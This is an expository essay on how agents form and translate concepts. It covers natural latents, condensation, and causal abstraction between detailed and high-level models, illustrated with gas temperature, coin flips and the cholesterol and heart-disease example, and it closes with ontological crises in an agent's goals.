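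Temperature is a latent variable, since people infer it from thermometers and never observe it directly. The theories in the earlier sections don't determine which latent variables an agent should use. The Solomonoff prior, for instance, weights a program by its length, regardless of how it works inside. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the general problem that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. If temperature is only one agent's bookkeeping device, another agent might predict the gas's behavior equally well without any corresponding concept.

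In practice, people's concepts do seem to match. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be far too few if they hadn't already narrowed down what a word might refer to. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) adds that separately trained neural networks seem largely to converge on common internal representations. It looks for conditions under which one agent can be certain its concepts will translate into another's.

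### Two distant chunks of gas

Take a sealed container of gas at equilibrium and two small chunks of it that are far apart. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be their exact molecular states. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable $\Lambda$ natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the two chunks are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

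Someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the other. The other condition is redundancy, which means that each chunk is enough to determine $\Lambda$ by itself:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. A cube of air a tenth of a millimetre across holds about 25 trillion molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Two distant chunks therefore give practically the same value, which makes temperature redundant. Temperature also mediates between them, because molecular collisions are chaotic and quickly scramble any other connection between the two ends of the container. Neighbouring chunks would not work as well, since molecules leaving one enter the other.

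Most other variables fail one of the conditions. A complete record of every molecule in chunk 1 mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about chunk 1 from chunk 2. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from chunk 2. A variable that records only whether the gas is above freezing is redundant, because it can be determined from either chunk, but it doesn't mediate. Even if we know that the gas is above freezing, the two chunks still share an exact temperature, so measuring one helps to predict the other.

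### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the chunks and $R$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $R$. Intuitively, any information the two chunks share must pass through $\Lambda$.

To see why, let $R$ be whether the gas is above freezing, and suppose that some value of $\Lambda$ gave even odds on $R$. The chunks are independent given that value, so half the time one would be above freezing and the other below. But this never happens, so no value of $\Lambda$ can leave $R$ uncertain. The same argument works for any other odds and any other redundant variable.

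A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same chunks determine each other, as a gas's temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Suppose that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of states of the two chunks. Each uses a latent variable that mediates between the chunks, but Alice doesn't know what Bob's variable is. She can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, this follows from the main theorem. For the converse, Bob might use the complete state of chunk 1 as his latent variable, or the complete state of chunk 2, since both mediate. Alice's variable must then be recoverable from chunk 1 alone and from chunk 2 alone, which is the definition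 of redundancy.

The guarantee covers only translation from Bob's variable to Alice's. If Bob tracks every molecule in chunk 1, his variable determines the temperature Alice tracks, but that temperature doesn't determine his variable. They can translate in both directions if both variables are natural.

Bob could also be a scientist who hasn't been born yet. General relativity has to agree with Newton's theory of gravity under ordinary conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check in advance which of their concepts will carry over to later theories in a similar way. A natural concept carries over to any new theory that makes the same predictions about the two parts of the world and fully explains how they interact. This would matter to an agent whose goal mentions the old concept.

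### Two batches of coin flips

Since natural latents are usually only approximate, the theorem has to allow for errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors with entropy, which is the average loss in bits of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits. $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once $Z$ is known.

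The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the largest entropy that $R$ still has for someone who sees only one of the observables. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the number of bits of information that the observables still share given $\Lambda$. For two observables, the theorem becomes

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \leq \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between them. The median is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both batches.

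Before Carol flips the coin, the median of the first batch has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who has seen only the second batch, its entropy averages 0.058 bits. Nearly all of the remaining entropy comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias has a 6% chance of being in that range, where the median has an entropy of roughly 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

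The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. A batch with 900 heads makes another batch with about 900 heads likely, but the median records only that heads were in the majority. The bias is approximately natural, but only if Carol divides the flips into large batches, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the same problem for 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of observables, so they recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500.

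### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the observables are independent given that shared value.

A ball that bounces in one of two closed rooms has a natural latent of this kind. Its position now and its position an hour from now both reveal which room it is in, but after an hour of bouncing they share no other information. In the general case Wentworth and Lorell describe, one part of a system's state stays the same over some period while another part gets thoroughly mixed. "Table" may be a good concept for a similar reason. Over an hour, a table keeps its shape while the vibrations of its molecules change completely.

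Many pairs of related variables have no natural latent. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin toss and $X_2$ is a report of it that is correct 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only variable that each of them determines exactly is a constant. A constant does not mediate between them and is not close to natural, because conditioning on it leaves all 0.53 bits of information that the toss and the report share. The toss itself mediates perfectly, but it is not close to natural either, because someone who sees only the report still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss.

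Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents don't always exist. They advise agents who want to communicate to look for parts of the world that have them, and to use words for those. They also suggest, but do not prove, that many well-optimized systems will end up using natural latents where they exist. A system with limited bandwidth benefits from the smallest variable that carries all the information one part of the world gives about another, and a system that must handle faulty inputs benefits from variables it can recover from any of several inputs.

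### Notebooks at an information desk

A world-model needs many latent variables, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) gives a theory of whole systems of latent variables. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags listing the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks are judged only by the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch, with less being better. The amount of text stored and the amount of thinking the clerk does don't count.

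Questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained differential equations, a visitor who asked about both subjects would make the clerk fetch the explanation twice. If one notebook covered everything, a visitor who asked only about fluids would make the clerk fetch the population dynamics too. The clerk fetches the least when differential equations are in a separate notebook with both tags.

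The gas works the same way. Suppose it is either hot or cold, with equal probability, and each of the two chunks has one private detail, such as whether a particular molecule is moving left or right, set by an independent fair coin toss. A chunk's state consists of the temperature and its own detail, so it has 2 bits of entropy, and the two chunks together have 3. The table shows how many bits the clerk fetches.

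| Arrangement | Question about one chunk | Question about both chunks |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook for each chunk | 2 | 4 |
| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for the temperature, one for each detail | 2 | 3 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 |

Only the arrangement that separates out the temperature is best for every visitor. The top row shows that one notebook per question is not perfect when a visitor asks related questions together, although a reader of Demski's post claimed that it always is.

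In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks become latent variables and the questions become what Eisenstat calls the given variables. The simple score for a set of questions $Q$ adds up the entropies of all the latent variables whose tags overlap $Q$:

$$\text{simple}(Q) = \sum_{Y \text{ fetched for } Q} H(Y)$$

This overstates the cost, because the clerk can use one notebook to interpret another. Suppose the molecule in each chunk always stands still when the gas is cold, and when the gas is hot it moves with probability 1/2. It then moves a quarter of the time overall, which gives the detail an entropy of 0.81 bits. But a clerk who has already read that the gas is cold needs no notebook for the detail, so on average half a bit is enough. The conditioned score allows for this:

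$$\text{conditioned}(Q) = \sum_{Y \text{ fetched for } Q} H(Y \mid \text{all latent variables above } Y)$$

One latent variable is above another if it has all the other's tags and at least one more. For a question about both chunks, the simple score is now $1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62$ bits, and the conditioned score is $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$ bits.

Neither score can be lower than the entropy of the answers, since the clerk must reconstruct the answers from the notebooks. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of questions. In the example with the standing molecules, the two chunks have a joint entropy of 2 bits and each chunk alone has 1.5 bits, so separating out the temperature is perfect by the conditioned score but not by the simple one.

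Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same given variables must correspond, and that two nearly perfect ones approximately correspond. A latent variable, taken together with everything above it, corresponds to its counterpart in the other system. In the three-bit example, one clerk might write down whether the molecule is moving left. Another might write "yes" for left if the gas is hot and for right if it is cold. The second clerk's entry alone doesn't show which way the molecule is moving, but the entry and the temperature together do.

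### How the two theories compare

For two given chunks, condensation and natural latents pick out the same concept. If a condensation of the chunks is perfect, answering a question about chunk 1 requires reading only information that chunk 1 determines, so chunk 1 determines the shared latent variable. The same holds for chunk 2, so the shared variable is redundant. Answering a question about both chunks requires reading no more information than their joint entropy, so the chunks must be independent given the shared variable. The shared variable therefore mediates between them as well, which makes it a natural latent. Conversely, any exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation when it is used as the shared variable.

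Condensation covers more cases when there are more variables. Suppose a building contains two boxes of gas, with two chunks in each box. The heating is on or off, each box has a valve that is open or closed, and each chunk has a detail of its own. Independent fair coin tosses settle all seven facts. Examining a chunk reveals whether the heating is on, whether the valve on its box is open, and the chunk's own detail.

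No natural latent covers all four chunks. The heating is the only fact that can be learned from every chunk, but two chunks in the same box also share a valve setting, so the heating doesn't mediate. A perfect condensation puts the heating in a notebook with four tags, each valve setting in a notebook with two tags, and each chunk's details in a notebook with one tag. Answering a question about two chunks then means reading $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$ bits if they are from the same box and $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$ bits if they are from different boxes, which is the fewest possible in each case.

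Natural latents still appear here. The heating is a natural latent between chunks in different boxes, and the heating and the valve setting together are a natural latent between chunks in the same box. The heating and both valve settings mediate among all four chunks. No single chunk determines all three of these values, but any three chunks do. This weaker kind of redundancy is like that of a die's bias, which 999 rolls determine.

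Another difference is that condensation keeps the private details, which are noise in the theory of natural latents. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world, and prefers to think of concepts as something agents can share. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's own mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since under certain conditions it too identifies a correct set of latent variables, up to relabelling.

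### Trees, branches and random walks

Perfect condensation is too strict for most real data, so in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) Eisenstat proposes a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latent variables, and each of them, together with those above it, must be nearly recoverable from any large enough part of the data it helps explain. The latent variables must also be nearly independent, apart from what they share through variables above them. If different latent variables also have sufficiently different tags, the latent variables of two such condensations should match one to one. Eisenstat describes this result informally and gives no proof.

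His example is a collection of dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations, so the observations together reveal its bias. He calls the example artificial and would like more realistic ones.

The ordinary concepts that an embedded agent needs are harder to fit into the theory. For example, a model of a picture of a tree might have one latent variable for the tree's overall shape and another for the shape of a branch. An observer who sees no part of the branch's area may not know the tree's shape well, so seeing that area should count towards recovering the tree's shape. But to keep the two concepts separate, the observer should be able to recover the tree's shape without relying on the branch. The theory can satisfy both requirements if the tree is much larger than the branch, but it has trouble with things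 of similar size.

A random walk raises the same issue. Suppose one observer summarizes a walk of 1,000 steps by its position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on. This is a reasonable way to organize the data because the two halves of the walk are independent given the position at step 500. But another observer could reasonably start at step 480 or 520 instead. Their variables don't match one to one, but each observer's variables can be estimated well from a few of the other's. By step 500, a walk is typically about 22 steps from its starting point, and someone who knows its position at steps 480 and 520 can estimate its position at step 500 to within about 3. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best correspondence possible. If it is, two agents might be able to translate everything in their world-models without sharing a single concept.

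### Data with no good division

Some data can't be condensed well. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes on a card whether they match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, so a visitor who asks about all three needs only 2 bits. In a perfect condensation, a notebook tagged with two of the facts could contain only what each of them reveals alone, since otherwise the clerk would fetch too much for a visitor who asks about one. But any two of the facts are independent, so that notebook would have to be empty. This leaves a separate notebook for each fact, and the clerk has to fetch 3 bits for a visitor who asks about all three.

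Even when a perfect condensation exists in terms of entropy, the clerk may not be able to write it down. One toss of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits of entropy, but recording it takes a whole symbol. Recording many tosses together would save space, but a visitor asking about one toss would then need the whole record. Demski concludes that condensation fits real codes less closely than Shannon's information theory does, because compression programs come very close to Shannon's limit.

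Both theories also assume that the agents have already divided the data in the same way, and a different division can produce a different concept. In the three-bit gas, $X_1$ was the temperature and the detail of chunk 1, and $X_2$ was the temperature and the detail of chunk 2. Suppose an agent instead kept $X_1$ but took its second observable to be the details of chunks 1 and 2. It would have the same three bits of data, but its natural latent would be the detail of chunk 1, and temperature would be noise.

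Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption openly. They usually picture observables that are separate in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't require this. One defence of the assumption is that the agents need to agree on only two parts of the world and may disagree about everything else. Eisenstat avoids the word "observables" because, as Demski explains, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski prefers to treat the given variables as the questions an agent is interested in. This makes the theory's starting point explicit but weakens its conclusion, since agents with different interests may form different concepts. Temperature seems to avoid this problem in practice because agents in the physical world have good reason to divide that world by place, but the reason comes from physics, not from either theory.

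### Translation at no cost

Even when these theorems guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines Alice's, the translation may be too hard for anyone to work out. If Bob's variable were the product of two large prime numbers and Alice's were the smaller prime, his would determine hers, but a real agent might never find the factors. The theorems therefore treat the agents as logically omniscient. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

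Demski makes a similar criticism of condensation, which measures how much text a clerk fetches but not how long the clerk takes to understand it. The tags also seem artificial, because a real filing system could have an index that told the clerk what to fetch. But with such an index, the best solution would be to write a separate answer for every possible request, and the theory would no longer produce any shared concepts. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. Penalizing only storage would favor compressing everything into one unreadable block, while penalizing only retrieval would favor writing all the answers separately. Useful concepts might emerge between these extremes, but nobody had worked this theory out.

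One reader of Demski's post was pessimistic about such mathematical frameworks in general, because they rely on questionable assumptions that make their theorems easy to misinterpret, and they leave out something as important as the amount of computation required. The objection about computation is hard to answer. The objection about assumptions seems too strong for the natural latent theorem, whose assumptions are few and explicit and whose proof takes a few lines. It is harder to find out how often the world meets those assumptions.

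### An agent's concepts of itself

Emmy cannot store a complete copy of herself, so her self-model has to be high-level. She might represent herself as tired or impatient, or as someone who usually turns left. We can test whether such concepts are natural by treating her complete states at noon and at one o'clock as the two observables. Impatience is redundant if we can infer it from either state alone, and it mediates if the two states share no other information.

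But Emmy has a memory. Suppose that 500,000 of her million bits stay the same from noon until one o'clock. Those bits are redundant because either state reveals them. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any variable that mediates between the two states determines all the redundant bits, which no short list of traits can do. If there is a natural latent, it contains at least as much information as the part of her memory that persists. A gas has a compact natural latent because collisions scramble nearly everything else about it, but a memory must resist scrambling to be useful. A natural concept can therefore be far too big for the agent it describes to store. Emmy could choose narrower observables, such as her behaviour on two different days, but her concepts of herself would then depend on that choice.

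Both theories also start from a fixed probability distribution over the data and look for the best way to describe it, without including the agent that does the describing. If Emmy is part of her own data, the concepts she adopts can change what they describe. Once she decides she is impatient, she may slow down and no longer fit the concept. Alice and Bob face a similar problem if each is part of what the other observes. To agree on the probabilities, they would have to predict each other, including which concepts each will use, so they would first need a solution to the grain of truth problem.

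## Cholesterol and heart disease: one system modelled at two levels

Once a gas has settled, its temperature has the same effects no matter how the gas reached it, so an agent can plan with the temperature and ignore the molecules. Other high-level variables, such as total cholesterol, can mislead an agent that plans with them. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) discusses the cholesterol example, which comes from Spirtes and Scheines (2004).

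Researchers once thought total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and they tested this by giving patients diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, while others found that it led to less. The current consensus is that low-density lipoprotein (LDL) raises the risk and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) lowers it. A diet can raise total cholesterol by raising either one.

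An invented formula shows the problem. Suppose that a patient's risk of heart disease, in percent, is

$$\text{risk} = 5 + 0.1 \times \text{LDL} - 0.2 \times \text{HDL}$$

and that total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a risk of 8%. A doctor now tells the patient to raise the total by 20.

| Change in diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
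|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises only LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 10% |
| Raises both equally | 140 | 60 | 200 | 7% |
| Raises only HDL | 130 | 70 | 200 | 4% |
| Raises LDL by 40, lowers HDL by 20 | 170 | 30 | 200 | 16% |

"Raise total cholesterol by 20" therefore has no single effect. The literature calls such an instruction an ambiguous manipulation.

### Two routes to a high-level prediction

A causal model has an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over outside influences. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Setting LDL to 150, for example, overrides whatever normally determines LDL but leaves the risk formula unchanged.

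Let $\tau$ be the function that turns a detailed state into a high-level one. Here it adds LDL to HDL and keeps the risk. An agent can predict the high-level result of an intervention in two ways. It can intervene in the detailed model and then apply $\tau$ to the result, or it can translate the intervention into high-level terms and carry it out in the high-level model. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes always give the same probabilities:

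$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,\text{do}(i)}\big) = P_H^{\,\text{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

$P_L$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities in the low-level and high-level models, and $\omega$ translates interventions. For cholesterol, the first route gives a risk of 10% when LDL is 150 and HDL is 50, and 4% when LDL is 130 and HDL is 70. The second route turns both interventions into "set the total to 200", which can have only one result in the high-level model, so no high-level equation can match both risks.

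The translation $\omega$ must also preserve the way interventions build on each other. Suppose a room has one bulb that is always lit and another that may or may not be, and the high-level model records only the number of lit bulbs. Removing the second bulb sets that number to 1, and removing the first as well sets it to 0. The agent only adds to its first intervention in the detailed model, but in the high-level model it has to undo "set the number to 1". Rubenstein and colleagues rule out translations like this one.

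They also prove that averages can replace the individual parts when the parts have equal total effects. Suppose two radiators heat four rooms, and each unit of power from either radiator adds 2 degrees in total, however unevenly it spreads them. Then the average room temperature depends only on the average power. In general, if each of $n$ causes has a total effect of $a$ per unit across $m$ outcomes, the average outcome rises by $an/m$ for each unit of the average cause, which is 1 degree here. LDL and HDL have different effects on heart disease, so the effect of changing their sum depends on which one changes.

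Whether a model is exact also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the patient's HDL is always 50 and every available diet changes only LDL. The risk is then exactly $0.1 \times \text{total} - 10$, so the patient can plan using total cholesterol alone. This no longer works if the patient finds a diet that raises HDL.

### How strict the definition should be

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If two models each have only one possible starting state and the modeller allows no interventions, each is an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes a thermostat and the other an election.

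Another of their examples involves a switch and a lamp. In one model the switch controls the lamp, and the agent may set the switch. In the other the two are unconnected, but the agent may only turn both on or both off. The allowed interventions produce the same results in both models, so each model counts as a transformation of the other, even though the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

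Beckers and Halpern therefore derive the translation of interventions from $\tau$ instead of choosing it separately. An intervention on the detailed model matches a high-level one only if the states it leaves possible map exactly onto the states the high-level one leaves possible. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 matches "set the total to 200", since both leave only the risk open. Setting LDL to 150 alone matches nothing, because the total could still be any number from 150 up. Their definition of a $\tau$-abstraction then requires

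$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(i)\big)$$

for every background condition $u$ and every allowed intervention $i$. Here $M_L$ and $M_H$ give the state that each model ends up in, and $\tau_U$ translates the background conditions. The equation has to hold in each condition separately, so a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide a mismatch. Every high-level state must also correspond to some detailed state.

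A strong abstraction also allows every conceivable high-level intervention, which is sometimes too strict a requirement. Suppose a picture has 100 by 100 pixels, and the variables in the high-level model are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. These halves share 2,500 pixels, so nobody can make the upper half entirely black and the left half entirely white. The two counts can still be useful, but an agent has to set them together.

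In a constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern expect to be the most useful kind, each high-level variable summarizes a separate cluster of low-level variables. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not. Unless the technical conditions exclude these examples, the conjecture is false, and an agent can't assume that faithful high-level variables always come from separate parts of the world.

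### Models that are only roughly right

Few scientific models pass an exact test. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of a model that reduces maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific to two variables. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, but the model's predictions only approximate what happens. They therefore measure the distance $d$ between the results of the two routes and call a model an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$ if, for the best choice of $\tau_U$,

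$$\max_{u,\,i}\; d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big) \leq \alpha$$

Suppose the agent considers only diets that raise this patient's total cholesterol from 180 to 200 without lowering either kind. The resulting risk is between 4% and 10%, so a high-level model that predicts 7% is never wrong by more than 3 percentage points.

Measuring error by the worst case can be too pessimistic. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to reach that average by overheating one corner and leaving the rest cold. Beckers and colleagues add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each way of carrying out a high-level intervention. If 90% of patients raise their total through LDL alone and 10% through HDL alone, a prediction of 10% has an average error of 0.6 points. The prediction is still wrong by 6 points for one patient in ten,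 so Beckers and colleagues also consider measuring the probability of a serious error.

Small errors in a detailed model can become large ones at the high level. In an election with 99 voters, a model that gets one vote wrong may predict the wrong winner.

### A total and its parts in the same model

So far, total cholesterol and its parts have been in separate models, but an agent that reasons about both might prefer a single model. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023), by Beckers, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, combines them by treating the sum as a constraint that must always hold, not as a cause. This makes the ambiguity explicit, because an agent that sets the total must also specify which part stops following its usual equation before predicting anything. For the patient above, setting the total to 200 and letting LDL adjust gives a risk of 10%, while letting HDL adjust gives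 4%.

Ordinary causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, have a deeper problem with such variables. Ideally, the paths in a graph show exactly which variables are independent given which others, according to a rule called d-separation. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show that this is generally impossible when one variable is a function of others. Their argument applies to a gas, its temperature and a thermometer with a random error:

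1. Given the temperature, the molecules reveal nothing more about the reading.
2. Given the molecules, the temperature reveals nothing more about the reading, since the molecules already determine it.
3. The reading does depend on the molecules and the temperature taken together.

Any graph with d-separations for the first two facts also implies that the reading is independent of both other variables, which contradicts the third fact. The natural graph, which runs from molecules to temperature to reading, does not represent the second fact.

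A factored space model starts instead from a set of independent sources of variation, called factors, and treats every variable as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

Suppose one factor determines LDL, another determines HDL, and a third covers everything else that affects whether the patient gets heart disease. The history of total cholesterol contains the LDL and HDL factors, and the history of the disease contains all three. LDL therefore comes before the total, which comes before the disease. LDL and HDL are structurally independent.

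Conditioning can change a history. If the doctor knows the total is 180, they can calculate the patient's HDL from the LDL. Given the total, the histories of LDL and HDL therefore each contain both factors, so LDL and HDL are no longer structurally independent. In general, a conditional history has to include any factors that the condition makes dependent on each other. With this definition, a factored space model can represent all three facts about the thermometer. Given the temperature, the history of the reading contains only the thermometer's random error, which is not in the history of the molecules. Given the molecules, the temperature is fixed and has an empty history.

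Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent, given a third, exactly when they are independent given that third variable under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. This excludes coincidental independence. For example, if two coins are fair, knowing the first toss doesn't help predict whether the tosses match, but if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, a match is slightly more likely when the first toss is heads.

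The theory implies that the patient's total cholesterol comes before the disease, but its definitions cover only independence and order, so an agent choosing a diet can't use them to work out what happens when someone raises the total. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers that question for a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, but the paper argues that an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions about interventions, so perhaps no causal graph over these two variables is adequate. It also warns that even when data single out one graph, that graph may mispredict interventions.

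### When to use the detailed model

Demski and Garrabrant point out that limited processing power forces an agent to rely mostly on its less accurate models, so it has to decide when to switch to a more accurate one. They think standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't explain well how to make that decision.

A known bound on the simpler model's error can sometimes show whether the detailed model is needed. Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose risk is above 12%. If the simpler model predicts 7% and is never wrong by more than 3 points, the detailed model can't change the decision. If the threshold is 8% instead, it can, and separate measurements of LDL and HDL may be worth their cost.

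The bound is hard to find because the agent must work through every allowed intervention in the detailed model, which is the work it hoped to avoid. This can still be worthwhile if the agent does it once and reuses the result, as in medicine, where one result is used for many patients. But the bound holds only for the interventions it covers. The diet that raises LDL by 40 and lowers HDL by 20 leads to a risk of 16%, 9 percentage points above the prediction.

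Without a bound, the agent has to guess, before running the detailed model, what it would predict. The agent's uncertainty about that prediction is logical uncertainty, and logical induction can't direct its effort to the questions that matter for a decision. Causal abstraction defines when two given models agree, but Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations of a model.

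A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that agents also switch between models at the same level. One model might group people into families, another into organizations and a third into ideologies. None of these groupings is a function of another, so no $\tau$ connects them directly. They are all functions of facts about individuals, just as the counts for the two halves of the picture are functions of the pixels. An agent can sometimes spot a contradiction without examining the individuals. If one model implies that the upper half has 5,000 black pixels and another implies that the left half has 1,000, at least one of them is wrong, because the first count would put 2,500 black pixels in the quarter that the halves share.

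### When the levels contradict each other

Demski and Garrabrant note that a contradiction between levels may be harmless, since high-level models are approximations, or may mean that one of the models needs revising. The cholesterol example suggests how an agent could tell these cases apart.

If the high-level model predicts a risk of 7% and the detailed model predicts 8%, the difference is within the known error and needs no explanation. But if two diets raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects, as in the early experiments, the high-level variable is too coarse and the agent should split it.

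The detailed model can also be wrong. Real total cholesterol includes a third kind, very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL). Suppose direct measurements give an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, which add up to 180, but the measured total is 205. If the measurements are sound, the agent can infer that its list of parts is incomplete. In practice, as *Causal Models with Constraints* explains, doctors often estimate LDL from the total, HDL and an inferred value for VLDL, so LDL isn't always measured more directly than the total.

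These tests assume that the agent knows how the two models correspond. Another commenter cited research for the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that people usually build the components of complex models for particular purposes, with assumptions they don't always state. When two such models disagree, the error may be in $\tau$ rather than in either model. Nobody has a general method for deciding whether to revise $\tau$ or one of the models.

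### The agent as chooser and as mechanism

Beckers and Halpern also mention human behaviour, which people can explain by neurons firing or by beliefs, desires and intentions. Emmy can likewise describe herself as a mechanism, a physical system whose state determines what she does, or as a chooser, who has beliefs and goals and picks an action.

For the two descriptions to be consistent, "Emmy believes it is raining" should have the same effect on her behaviour whether she looked out of the window or edited her own memory. If the edit also erases her memory of where she left her umbrella, the effects of the belief depend on how she acquired it, as with total cholesterol. A self-description that works in ordinary life can fail once an agent starts to modify itself.

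Her actions raise a harder problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. Its program searches for proofs of statements of the form "taking \$5 leads to $x$, and taking \$10 leads to $y$". If it proves one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes \$5, and otherwise it takes \$10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it takes \$5.

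1. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes \$10 it gets nothing".
2. If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take \$5.
3. $P$ would then be true. The agent would get \$5, and since it wouldn't take \$10, anything would follow logically from the supposition that it did.
4. The agent's axioms can prove all this, so by Löb's theorem, which also made the two FairBots cooperate, they prove $P$.

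The agent finds the proof and takes the smaller bill. It has reasoned about itself as a mechanism, and viewed that way, taking \$10 is impossible. A causal model avoids this mistake by replacing the equation for the action with "take \$10" and leaving the payment rule unchanged, so the agent would get \$10.

But an intervention on an action can be ambiguous too. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent and its copy run a program that defects, so each gets 1. "The agent cooperates instead" could mean changing the program they both run, so that both cooperate and the agent gets 2. It could also mean changing only this agent's output, so that the copy still defects and the agent gets 0. Causal decision theory uses the second reading, while the argument that identical programs can't choose differently fits the first. Causal abstraction shows that the two sides are evaluating different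 low-level changes with the same high-level description, but it doesn't settle which change counts as the agent's choice.

Emmy can also change herself by describing herself, as when she decides that she is impatient. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a theory of causality across levels might help with self-referring systems, which may have no separate levels.

Rubenstein and colleagues give a more definite result for systems that settle down over time. Suppose Emmy works each day for 2 hours plus half the hours she predicted the day before, and each day she moves her prediction halfway towards the hours she worked the day before. Both numbers approach 4. A high-level model that ignores the days and treats her prediction and her work as causes of each other is then an exact transformation of the daily process. For example, if someone kept her prediction fixed at 6, she would work 5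 hours in both models.

This depends on the process settling down. If Emmy instead worked 12 hours minus twice her prediction, her prediction and her hours would match at 4, but from any other starting point they would keep swinging above and below 4. The high-level model would still have a solution, but Emmy would never reach it.

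## A goal stated in a model that turns out to be wrong

When researchers found that LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease, doctors could drop the advice to lower total cholesterol, because their aim was to reduce heart disease. An agent whose final goal refers to something that its better model doesn't contain has no deeper goal to guide it, and faces an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them. The agent then can't tell which states of the world meet its goal, so it can't plan.

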